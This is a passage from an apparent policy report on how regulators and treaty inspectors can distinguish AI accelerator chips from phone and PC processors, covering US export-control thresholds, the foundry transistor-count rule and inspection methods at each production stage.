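Nvidia also advertises a speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100. That figure applies only to sparse matrices, in which enough of the weights are zero for the chip to skip half the work. The bureau calculates TPP from the speed for dense matrices. Using the sparse figure would make the H100's TPP about twice as high.

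The definition covers any circuit that multiplies and adds, whether the designer calls it a GPU, a neural processor or something else. It counts all the processing units on a chip together, so the A19 Pro's total includes its neural engine and its graphics processor. Apple rated the neural engine in its 2023 phone processor, the A17 Pro, at 35 trillion operations per second. If the A19 Pro's neural engine is about as fast and its graphics processor adds another 15 trillion, the chip might manage 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of about 400. This is a rough estimate, but even a phone chip twice as fast would be far slower than an H100.

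Google's TPU 8t, released in 2026, can do 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second, according to heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators*. The table's figure for Rubin is Nvidia's advertised training speed.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | TPP | Phones needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A19 Pro (estimate) | 50 | 8 | 400 | 1 |
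| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 | 40 |
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 | 4 | 50,400 | 126 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 | 4 | 140,000 | 350 |

On paper, 40 iPhones have the computing power of one H100. They would cost about $44,000 at the iPhone 17 Pro's starting price of $1,099. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s in 2025 at around $500,000, or about $31,000 each, so the phones would cost more even if they worked as well.

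The draft treaty prohibits training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 running constantly at its full 16-bit speed would take 32 years to do that many, and an A19 Pro would take nearly 1,300. Outside monitored facilities, the treaty also bans groups of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would still need two years to reach the training limit.

By TPP alone, the phones of 640 office workers would match those 16 H100s. If the roughly one billion phones sold in a year were all as fast as the A19 Pro, they would match 25 million H100s. Adding up TPP is therefore meaningful only for chips that can work together. A US limit from November 2026 reflects this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets new licensing rules for data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison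 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, about 760 H100s, in a single data centre or in several that are networked to share work.

### Performance density and the current thresholds

The US rules also use performance density, which is

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (mm²)

The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. The A19 Pro's performance density is about 4, on a die of roughly 100 square millimetres.

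Entry 3A090 of the US control list combines the two measures. A chip falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

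These figures come from the text the Bureau of Industry and Security published in February 2025. Morrison Foerster list four main changes in the November 2026 rule, none of which alters the thresholds. Neither entry covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 unless its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. Some gaming GPUs have a TPP above 4,800.

The A19 Pro meets the density condition in the last row, but the rule doesn't cover it because its TPP is only a quarter of the 1,600 minimum. It would also qualify for the exemption for chips not meant for data centres. A limit on density alone would be a poor way to identify AI chips, since phone chips also have to fit a lot of computing into a small area. A single limit at a TPP of 4,800 would be twelve times the A19 Pro's TPP and still well below the H100's.

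### Why the rule limits density

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original definition of a restricted chip with the current two entries. The original definition combined computing speed with interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The new one dropped interconnect bandwidth and added the performance density test, according to the National Law Review.

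Without a density test, a designer could avoid a limit on TPP by making smaller chips. Suppose a designer divides an AI chip with a TPP of 9,600 and an area of 800 square millimetres into three equal chips. Each has a TPP of 3,200, which is below 4,800, and a buyer who mounts all three on one circuit board gets roughly the original performance. But each small chip still has a density of 12, so it falls under the second row of the table.

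To bring the density below 5.92, the designer would have to spread each small chip over more than 540 square millimetres, twice its original size. The chip would then come under 3A090.b. Avoiding 3A090.b as well would take more than 2,000 square millimetres, over seven times the original size. Silicon from an advanced foundry is expensive, so the test discourages splitting a chip without banning small chips as such.

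The designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap die from an old production line, because the applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, a three-dimensional type that foundries introduced at around the 16-nanometre node. Putting several small dies into one package doesn't help either, because the rule adds up their TPP.

A die with a performance density of 5.92 reaches the TPP limit of 4,800 at 811 square millimetres, which is close to the largest die a lithography machine can expose. In effect, the rule bars smaller chips from being denser than a full-sized chip at the TPP limit, but chips with a TPP below 1,600 are exempt at any density. Ten chips just under that floor would together match an H100's TPP, though connecting ten chips to do the work of one uses more power and slows the exchange of data.

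### How inspectors can measure a chip's matrix hardware

The simplest evidence is the data sheet. A company that sells AI chips openly wants customers to know their speed, so it has little reason to understate it. The US rule relies on this and uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims. But a company trying to disguise an AI chip does have a reason to understate its speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in January 2025 that buyers who want to divert restricted chips may misstate their performance, and that the foundry may struggle to check. The bureau therefore lets foundries rely on figures from chip designers that it has approved or authorised, but not on a statement from the end user.

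An inspector can benchmark a finished chip by timing a large matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 8,192 by 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations. With 16-bit numbers, an H100 at full speed would need 1.1 milliseconds, and a phone with a TPP of 400 would need about 44 milliseconds. The January 2026 rule on sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) relies on tests of this kind. Under the rule, the testing laboratory chooses the sample itself and checks TPP, interconnect bandwidth and memory.

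A benchmark can prove that a chip has the hardware but not that it lacks it, because the maker could have switched off some of the matrix units or lowered the clock speed in software, and could undo this after the inspection. Such limits can even be removed by accident, as happened in 2021 when Nvidia released a driver to developers that lifted the software limit on cryptocurrency mining from its RTX 3060 gaming card. A benchmark also comes too late for a treaty that monitors chips from the wafer onward.

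The design file is available before production and includes every matrix unit, whether or not the maker later switches it off. If inspectors can count the multiply-and-add cells, they can estimate the TPP from

TPP = 2 × (number of cells) × (clock speed in GHz) × (bit length) ÷ 1,000

The H100 has 270,336 cells and a clock speed of 1.83 GHz, so its TPP is about 15,800. The layout doesn't show the clock speed, but a rough guess is often enough. At anything from 1 to 3 GHz, the H100's TPP would be between about 8,700 and 26,000, well above the limit of 4,800. The clock speed would matter much more for a chip near the limit.

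Counting the cells is the hard part, because the design file describes billions of shapes and an inspector has to work out which of them form multipliers and what kind of numbers they handle. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers it difficult to judge a chip's performance from its design file, and notes that contracts may prohibit a foundry from analysing a customer's file. A treaty could override such contracts, but inspectors would then also read the confidential designs of phone companies.

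Analysts can photograph a die without the designer's cooperation. They remove the package and strip away the layers of wiring to expose the silicon, where matrix units tend to show up as blocks of repeated circuits. TechInsights mapped the layout of the A19 Pro this way. A photograph gives the exact die area, which inspectors need to calculate performance density, and shows units that the maker has switched off. It doesn't give the clock speed, and it may leave the bit length unclear. Blocks that process images or radio signals may also look like matrix units. The analysis destroys the chip, but one sample is enough for a whole design if inspectors can confirm that the other chips were made from the same masks.

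A photograph and a benchmark work well together because the photograph sets an upper limit on the chip's computing hardware and the benchmark sets a lower limit. If both indicate a TPP typical of a phone chip, the chip is very unlikely to be a disguised H100. If the photograph suggests much more computing hardware than the benchmark does, inspectors have good reason to ask the maker why.

### What TPP leaves out

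TPP doesn't account for memory. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368, only 15% of the H100's, but its higher memory bandwidth can make it faster than the H100 at generating an answer for one user. The Federal Register rule avoids this problem by limiting both TPP, to 21,000, and memory bandwidth. Based on AMD's published speed, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so it only just qualifies.

TPP also leaves out the links between chips. An H100 can send 450 GB/s to its neighbours, while an iPhone 17 Pro can send at most 1.25 GB/s through its USB port. Chips that train a model together must exchange corrections to its weights after each round of training. For a model with 70 billion parameters and two bytes per correction, the corrections total 140 GB, which an H100 could send in about 0.3 seconds and a phone in nearly two minutes. Their slow links, more than their TPP, make 40 phones a poor substitute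 for an H100.

Designers can also make a chip more useful for AI without changing its TPP. Google's TPU 8i, a version of its new TPU built for running models, has a separate circuit that combines results from its processing units. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* says this circuit cuts on-chip delays by up to a factor of five. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* reports that the TPU 8i also has three times as much fast on-chip memory as its predecessor. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, argue that AI hardware now has to "do more than just add floating point operations per second".

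TPP is also based on a theoretical maximum that chips rarely sustain. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on H100s in 2024, it got 38–43% of their rated 16-bit speed. A phone would probably sustain an even smaller share over a long run, because it has no fan and slows down when it gets hot. Rated speeds may therefore understate the difference between phone chips and AI chips.

The number format can greatly change a chip's TPP. Nvidia advertises two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, 35,000 trillion operations per second for training and 50,000 for running models. These speeds give TPPs of 140,000 and 200,000, a difference of nearly four times an H100's TPP. Very short numbers are less useful in training than in running a finished model, so a high TPP based on 4-bit speed can exaggerate how useful a chip is for training.

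Published figures don't always make the number format clear. heise online gives a combined speed of 11.6 exaflops (11.6 million trillion operations per second) for 1,152 TPU 8i chips and describes these as 8-bit operations. That is about 10,000 trillion operations per second per chip, or a TPP of roughly 80,000. But the same article calls the TPU 8t, at 12,600 trillion 4-bit operations per second, about 25% faster. This comparison makes sense only if both figures are for 4-bit operations, in which case the TPU 8i's TPP is about 40,000. Either value is far above any limit in entry 3A090, but the same confusion could make a chip with a true TPP of 3,000 appear to have a TPP of 6,000, which is above the 4,800 limit.

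## Sorting chips at the foundry by transistor count

A foundry may not know how fast a customer's finished chips will be or what memory they will use. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security gave foundries a cruder test that they can apply themselves, based on the process node and the number of transistors. Export lawyers call this the foundry due diligence rule. It is the only major rule that already separates AI chips from other chips made on the same production lines.

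The rule is still in force in December 2026, though the bureau has amended it three times. In February 2025 it republished the full text of entry 3A090 but corrected only the table of licence requirements. In April 2026 it gave chip designers more time to apply for approval. In November 2026 it stopped foundries from using the transistor count to clear chips from designers in certain countries. Morrison Foerster's summary of the November amendment mentions no change to the transistor limits.

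The consequences of failing the test have changed more. At first, a foundry needed a licence to send a chip that failed anywhere in the world. That requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a global licensing scheme that the government published a day before the due diligence rule. In May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The due diligence rule remained in effect, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Foundries now need a licence to send these chips to China, Russia and other countries on US security lists. They also need one for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

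### Why the bureau chose to count transistors

From October 2023, foundries had only a warning sign, Red Flag 19, to go by. A product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM probably needed a licence. The foundry then had to ask who would use the chip, where and for what. If the answers didn't settle the matter, it was supposed to consult the bureau or apply for a licence.

The bureau later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed its limits on computing speed, and the warning sign did not help foundries identify them. Nvidia's L4, for example, has 35.8 billion transistors and no HBM, so it meets neither part of the test. But Nvidia sells it for data centres, so its TPP of about 1,900 and performance density of about 6.6 are enough to bring it under 3A090.a.

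Lowering the TPP limit would not have helped foundries, because they can't rely on a customer's figure for TPP and often can't calculate it from the design file. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided that "verifiable technical metrics" would work better. A foundry always knows the node, because it runs the process, and it can work with the company that packages the chip to determine the finished chip's transistor count.

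The packaging company matters because a customer could order dies with just under the permitted number of transistors from the foundry, then pay another company to join two of them in one package. The bureau had good reason to worry about deception, because in 2024 analysts found dies that TSMC had made for the Chinese designer Sophgo inside a Huawei AI chip.

### How a foundry applies the rule

Red Flag 19 left foundries to decide when to be suspicious. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry has to treat every advanced logic chip as an AI chip until someone with the right standing shows otherwise. The procedure has five steps:

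1. The foundry checks whether it made the chip on a 16/14-nanometre node or a newer one, or with non-planar transistors. If so, it must presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centres.
2. If the bureau has approved or authorised the chip's designer, a data sheet or similar statement from that designer can clear the chip. It must show that the TPP and performance density are below the limits in 3A090.a.
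3. If the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and countries under US arms embargoes, it can clear the chip by attesting that the transistor count is below the limit.
4. If an approved packaging company does the packaging, that company can make the same statement.
5. If nobody can clear the chip, the foundry must follow the licensing rules for AI chips.

The starting presumption covers the processors in practically all new phones, PCs and game consoles, because foundries introduced 16/14-nanometre nodes in the mid-2010s. The bureau expected it to catch a "substantial number of low-risk transactions" and wrote steps 2 to 4 to let them through. The presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a shop that exports iPhones doesn't have to prove anything about the processors inside them.

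The limit on transistors depends on the year of export and, from 2027, on whether the package contains HBM.

| Year of export | Limit with HBM (billion transistors) | Limit without HBM (billion transistors) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30, if taken literally |
| 2029 onwards | 30 | 40 |

HBM makes no difference to the test until 2027. In 2026, a chip with 29 billion transistors passes even with HBM, and one with 31 billion fails even without it. This is surprising, given how well HBM separates AI chips from phone and PC chips. From 2027, the bureau raises the limit only for packages without HBM, to allow for rising transistor counts in ordinary chips.

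The rule's text seems to omit 2028 by mistake. It sets a limit of 35 billion transistors for exports "completed in 2027" and 40 billion for 2029 or later. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but it repeated the gap when it republished the text in February 2025. It also left in a paragraph under which foundries are to presume that chips "below" 30 billion transistors are AI chips. The bureau's explanation of the rule uses "exceeding", which is the only reading that makes sense.

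### Estimating the number of transistors

A foundry can estimate the count without opening the design file:

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area (mm²)

Transistor density is the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimetre. For a package with several dies, the foundry or packaging company adds up the transistor counts of the logic dies made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer node, or with non-planar transistors. Memory dies don't count, so a stack of HBM adds to the total only if it has an advanced logic die at the bottom.

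This method normally overestimates the transistor count, because no real chip packs transistors at the maximum density everywhere. If the estimate is still below the limit, the foundry can stop there. If it is above the limit, the foundry may use standard design-verification software to count the transistors in the design file. This requires access to the file, but the foundry doesn't have to work out what the circuits do, which is the difficult part of estimating TPP.

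The table compares the quick estimate with the designer's published transistor count. Foundries rarely publish absolute densities, so the densities used here are analysts' estimates for the densest logic circuits on each TSMC node. The areas of the Apple chips are also analysts' figures.

| Chip | Node | Density (million per mm²) | Die area (mm²) | Estimate (billion) | Published count (billion) |
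|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro, 2023 phone processor | 3 nm (N3B) | 197 | 104 | 20 | 19 |
| Apple A19 Pro, 2025 phone processor | 3 nm (N3P) | 224 | about 100 | 22 | none |
| Apple M4, tablet and laptop processor | 3 nm (N3E) | 216 | about 166 | 36 | 28 |
| Apple M1 Max, large laptop processor | 5 nm (N5) | 138 | 432 | 60 | 57 |
| Nvidia H100, AI chip | 5 nm class (4N) | 138 | 814 | 112 | 80 |

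For the H100, the estimate is 138 million transistors per square millimeter × 814 square millimeters, or about 112 billion transistors. That is 40% more than Nvidia's own figure, but both are far above the 30 billion limit. The A19 Pro passes on the quick estimate alone. The M4's estimate is above the limit but its real count is just below it, so the M4 would need the more exact count if Apple were not an approved designer.

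The M1 Max fails either way, although it is a laptop processor from 2021 with no HBM. Its 2023 successor, the M3 Max, has 92 billion transistors, more than an H100. Apple used them for processor cores, graphics and on-chip memory, and the chip's TPP is well below 1,600. Transistor count measures how much circuitry a chip has but doesn't distinguish matrix units from other circuitry, so it can't be used to separate a large PC processor from an AI chip.

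The estimate also depends on which density figure the foundry uses. Analysts long put the density of TSMC's 5-nanometre node at about 171 million transistors per square millimetre, until closer measurements lowered the figure to 138 million. Using the higher figure would raise the estimate for the H100 to 139 billion transistors, and the estimate for a 200-square-millimetre chip from 28 billion to 34 billion, which is over the limit. A foundry knows its own process well enough to avoid this error, but outside inspectors would have to get the density from the foundry or measure it.

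Small AI chips can pass the test, although the bureau considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit is an advanced AI chip. The H100 has a TPP of 15,824 and 80 billion transistors, or about 198 units of TPP per billion transistors. At that ratio, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, which is above the 4,800 limit in 3A090.a. Its actual TPP might be somewhat lower, because a small chip has to use a larger share of its area for connections to memory and other chips.

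Newer designs get more TPP from each transistor. Nvidia says Rubin has 336 billion transistors, and its TPP is 140,000, or about 417 per billion transistors. At that rate, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 12,500, although much of the gain over the H100 comes from using 4-bit numbers. A fixed transistor limit therefore lets through faster AI chips as designs improve.

### Why the limit drifts towards phone chips

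As nodes get denser, a chip needs less area to reach 30 billion transistors. Dividing 30 billion by a node's transistor density gives the area at which the quick estimate reaches that limit.

| TSMC node | Density (million per mm²) | Area at 30 billion (mm²) | Area at 40 billion (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 | 1,379 |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 | 440 |
| 5 nm | 138 | 217 | 290 |
| 3 nm (N3P) | 224 | 134 | 179 |
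| 2 nm | 313 | 96 | 128 |

On the 16-nanometre node, no single die can reach the limit, because it would have to be larger than the lithography field. To reach the limit on the 7-nanometre node, a chip would have to be more than three times the size of a phone processor. On the 2-nanometre node, a chip slightly smaller than a phone processor can reach it.

A 100-square-millimetre phone processor on that node would have an estimated 31 billion transistors, just over the 2026 limit. If its real count were as close to the estimate as the A17 Pro's, it would have about 29 billion and could pass once the foundry had checked the design file. In 2027 the limit rises to 35 billion, so the chip would pass on the quick estimate alone. The 2028 limit, taken literally, would make the foundry check the file again, and in 2029 the chip would pass easily.

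The higher limits give ordinary chips a little more time before they exceed them. Between 2026 and 2029 the limit for chips without HBM rises by a third, while the move from N3P to 2-nanometre production alone increases transistor density by about 40%. Designers could use the extra density to make smaller phone processors, but they have usually kept the area about the same and added features.

Raising the limit also lets more AI chips through. The L4, with 35.8 billion transistors, is above the limits for 2026 and 2027. By an exact count it would fall below the 2029 limit of 40 billion, and since it has no HBM, a foundry could clear it as an ordinary chip. A treaty could set a separate limit for each node to keep phone processors safely below it, but the limit for the newest node would then have to be so high that larger AI chips would also pass.

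### What the lists of designers add

Most large designers of ordinary chips don't have to rely on the transistor count. The original list of approved designers named 33 companies, including the phone-processor designers Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, as well as Intel, AMD and Nvidia. When Apple tells TSMC that the M3 Max has a low TPP, TSMC may accept the figure, even though the chip has more transistors than an H100. Approval doesn't exempt Nvidia's AI chips from export controls, because a truthful data sheet for an H100 shows that it falls under 3A090.a.

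The list lets foundries use the better measure, TPP, when they have reason to trust the company reporting it. A committee of US agencies decides which companies to trust by looking at their compliance with export controls, ownership, history of buying advanced chips and ability to prevent diversion. Applicants must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials. Companies can't apply if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that these companies could face pressure to give foundries false information.

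Authorised designers are companies that the bureau has not yet vetted but considers lower-risk because of where they are based. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and have no parent company in Macau or an embargoed country. They must also give the foundry information about themselves and their products, which the foundry sends to the bureau every quarter along with the number of chips sold.

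For each authorised designer, the foundry fills in a form with 21 questions to check whether the designer might be a front for someone else. These include whether the company lacks a website, is overpaying, or has listed a freight forwarder as the final destination. If any answer is yes, the foundry has to investigate before it goes ahead. The questions can expose a shell company whose chip looks ordinary, which no measurement of the die could do.

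The original rule automatically gave eligible designers temporary authorised status, lasting until 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply for full approval and the bureau more time to process applications. After that date, only designers that have applied keep the status, and only for 180 days from their application. A small company with a large but harmless chip could then need a licence because the bureau had not finished processing its application. In its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade group, had already raised questions about the foundry provisions.

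Small designers without approved status had been the main users of the transistor-count routes, according to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). Since the November 2026 amendment, foundries and packaging companies can no longer use those routes for designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Russia and other listed countries of concern, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in South-East Asia and ordering AI chips in pieces that each stay below the limit.

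The change also affects chips that easily pass the technical test. In 2025 the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi released its own 3-nanometre phone processor, the XRING O1. It has 19 billion transistors and no HBM, so under the original rule a foundry or approved packaging company could have cleared it by transistor count. Under the amended rule, Xiaomi's Beijing headquarters rule out the transistor-count routes as well as approved status, so a foundry has to presume that the XRING O1 is a data-centre AI chip.

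## Inspecting a production line when the maker may be lying

The US foundry rule depends on honest reports from foundries. TSMC has good reason to comply, since it relies on American equipment and risks heavy fines. An inspector under an international treaty can't count on honest reports, because the government that hosts the factory may want secret AI chips and order the foundry to help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes opponents of this kind, states with plenty of money and technical skill.

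Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody can yet make frontier AI chips in a hidden factory, because the plant would be too large and complex to build in secret. Inspectors therefore know where to go. The harder problem is determining whether a known factory that makes phone processors is also making AI chips.

Published proposals give little detail on how to solve this problem. Only three of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories. One of them, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips, perhaps midway through production, or stay at the factory permanently. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a more detailed scheme that combines instruments on the chipmaking machines, checks on the materials a factory buys, searches for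 hidden rooms and a permanent watch at the gates. Baker identifies at least five separate chances to detect a large secret stock of AI chips, but leaves open which chips should count as AI chips.

### Checkpoints from design file to loading dock

| Checkpoint | What an inspector could see | Marker | Secrets at risk | State of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design file and masks | Every circuit, before production starts | Matrix units | The customer's entire design | Engineers can do it, but no standard test exists |
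| Wafers | Number of wafers, size and pattern of the dies | Via count on memory wafers; only hints on logic wafers | Order volumes | Ready for counting |
| Dies | Circuit layout under a microscope | Matrix units | Layout of the sampled design | Works in laboratories on older nodes |
| Packaging | Memory stacks beside the processor | HBM | Package layout, order volumes | Ready |
| Final test | Computing speed and memory bandwidth | Both | Performance before launch, share of faulty chips | Routine, but the maker can hold a chip back |
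| Shipment | Number, weight and x-ray image of packages | HBM | Customers and order volumes | Ready for counting, weak for identification |

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes starting even earlier, with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which sell chip design software. These companies could help ensure that only legitimate organisations use their tools, and only for permitted work. The proposal is meant for treaties that restrict research into better AI chips, such as the draft by Scher and colleagues.

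The design file contains the most information, but a dishonest foundry could show inspectors the file for a phone processor and make its masks from a different one, so inspectors have to check the masks against the file. Mask makers already do this by machine to find defects, so the equipment exists. But the shapes on a mask differ from those in the design file, because software distorts them to compensate for the blurring of light. Inspectors would have to repeat that step themselves or trust the foundry to have done it honestly.

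A foundry's own software records each wafer's route through hundreds of production steps. Because the foundry could falsify those records, Baker suggests using separate instruments on the machines or their power supplies to measure how much the factory really produces.

Packaging is the best place to look for HBM. Packaging plants already use x-rays to find faulty joints, and the same images can show memory stacks. Nvidia's Blackwell has two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in one package, according to Epoch AI. The number of stacks is not secret, since anyone can count them once the product is on sale.

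At final test, the factory's machines send signals through one block of circuits after another to find faults. A complete test program is therefore close to a list of what the chip contains. But a lying maker could leave the matrix units out of the program, so inspectors would need the design file to know whether the program was complete.

Chips are hard to identify at a loading dock, but it's a good place to start a chain of custody, a record of who holds each chip at every moment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites may soon be able to train one model together. Baker would add cameras and GPS devices to the vehicles that carry the chips.

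### One decision for each design

A foundry can print the same pattern on thousands of wafers with one set of masks, so inspectors can classify a design once and then check only that new chips match it. TSMC made nearly 12,000 products for just over 500 customers in 2024, many of them on old nodes that a treaty could ignore. Classifying the rest would take a lot of work, but far less than judging billions of chips individually.

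Digital fingerprints would also limit how often a company has to reveal its secrets. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and changing any part of the file changes the code. Apple could show the A19 Pro's design file to one team of inspectors, who would keep only its fingerprint. The inspectors could later use the fingerprint to confirm that Apple's file was still the same without holding a copy.

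They would then have to check that the chips match the file. If a cheating manufacturer replaces a fraction f of the chips in a batch, the chance that n random samples all look right is

(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are fakes, 300 samples will include at least one fake about 95% of the time, however big the batch is. But 1% of ten million phone processors is 100,000 chips. A manufacturer who hid only 1,000 GPU dies among the ten million would have replaced 0.01% of them, and inspectors would need about 30,000 samples for the same chance of finding one.

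Checking whole wafers is much easier, because one mask set normally prints the entire wafer. Ten million phone processors, at 600 to a wafer, fill about 17,000 wafers. A thousand H100-sized GPU dies, at about 60 to a wafer, fill another 17. A camera that photographed every wafer would pick out those 17 by their larger dies, without a microscope.

The camera wouldn't detect an AI die the size of a phone processor, so inspectors would still have to take some dies to a laboratory. They would also need rules for prototype wafers that carry several designs and for revised designs. A company that finds an error in its chip often replaces only a few of the masks, and inspectors would have to decide whether the revised chip still counts as the design they approved.

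### Matching a chip to its design file

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its design code among the problems that still need research. The nearest thing to a field test is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, in which Puschner, Moos and colleagues looked for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes secretly made to a chip during manufacturing.

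The researchers had four chips from older nodes and their design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team altered the files, in ten places per chip. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible and photographed it with an electron microscope. Its software then compared the pictures with the altered files, one standard cell at a time. A standard cell is a small ready-made circuit that usually carries out one logical operation.

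| Node | Cells in the chip | Area examined (mm²) | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) reports that researchers found 37 of 40 changes to the chips, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, where a speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected a clean room and a better microscope to help.

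Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, analysed the same pictures with a new software method and found every change on every node, including the three missed earlier. But they also found cells that do different jobs and look practically identical in these pictures, and there were more of them on the smaller nodes. A skilled attacker could use such cells to make a change that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

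That is a serious problem for anyone looking for a Trojan, which may need only a few altered cells, but it matters much less to an inspector looking for a disguised AI chip. The H100 has 270,336 multiply-and-add circuits, each made of many standard cells, and nobody could hide that much hardware by swapping a few cells for lookalikes.

Time is a bigger obstacle. At the speed of the 28-nanometre test, one microscope would need five months to photograph a 100-square-millimetre phone processor and about three and a half years to photograph an H100. A 3-nanometre chip has much finer details, so it would presumably take longer. Inspectors could photograph random spots instead. If hidden matrix units covered 10% of a die, 50 random spots would have only a 0.5% chance of missing them all. If each spot were a tenth of a millimetre wide, the 50 pictures would cover half a square millimetre and take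 about 19 hours at the speed of the 28-nanometre test.

Dorschel and colleagues note that x-rays, unlike the electron microscope method, can leave a chip intact, but so far x-ray methods either need a particle accelerator or produce less detailed pictures. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on a few destroyed samples and the wafer photographs to verify the rest of the chips.

### Counting memory stacks and packages

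Inspectors could also find evidence of undeclared AI chips without seeing one, by comparing the parts a country has with the chips it declares. The largest number of chips a company can build is the smallest of these three figures:

- logic dies available ÷ dies per chip
- HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per chip
- packages its plants can complete

Each Huawei Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, so a count of either part can be used to estimate how many chips Huawei could make. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) estimated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for about 1.45 million chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* gave a count of 13 million HBM stacks, enough for 1.6 million chips. The two estimates come from the same firm, but they cover different parts from different suppliers and suggest a stock of similar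 size.

SemiAnalysis also put Huawei's shipments at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. If all the other chips in both years were 910Bs, the shipments needed nearly 2 million dies, which would leave about 900,000 of the TSMC dies. The remainder would be larger if some of the chips used SMIC dies, and smaller if Huawei ruined some dies during packaging.

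Inspectors can also compare a packaging plant's declared output with the number of wafers it uses. The shared base of each CoWoS package is cut from a 300-millimetre wafer, which has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. If each base takes up 4,300 square millimetres, a wafer has room for 16 at most, and fewer in practice because square bases leave gaps at the edge. A plant that uses 1,000 of these wafers a month can't complete more than 16,000 packages. If it could fit 12 on a wafer but declared only 6,000 packages, inspectors would want to know what happened to the other 6,000.

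Even a small error in the count could hide many AI chips. Suppose the world's factories declare ten million AI chips in a year, each with eight memory stacks. A 1% error in the count of 80 million stacks would be 800,000 stacks, enough for 100,000 chips. The draft treaty's limit outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s. Memory makers also throw away faulty stacks, so a cheating company could report good stacks as scrap unless inspectors watched the scrap being destroyed.

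Counting HBM also misses AI chips that don't use it, such as Nvidia's L4, and any stacks a country bought before inspections began. It could also have missed the Samsung HBM that reached China through Taiwan attached to simple processors. According to SemiAnalysis, the packaging company SPIL mounted it next to a cheap 16-nanometre die, so on paper every stack had gone into a finished chip that wasn't an AI chip. To detect this, an inspector would have had to ask why such a simple processor needed such expensive memory.

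### The Sophgo case

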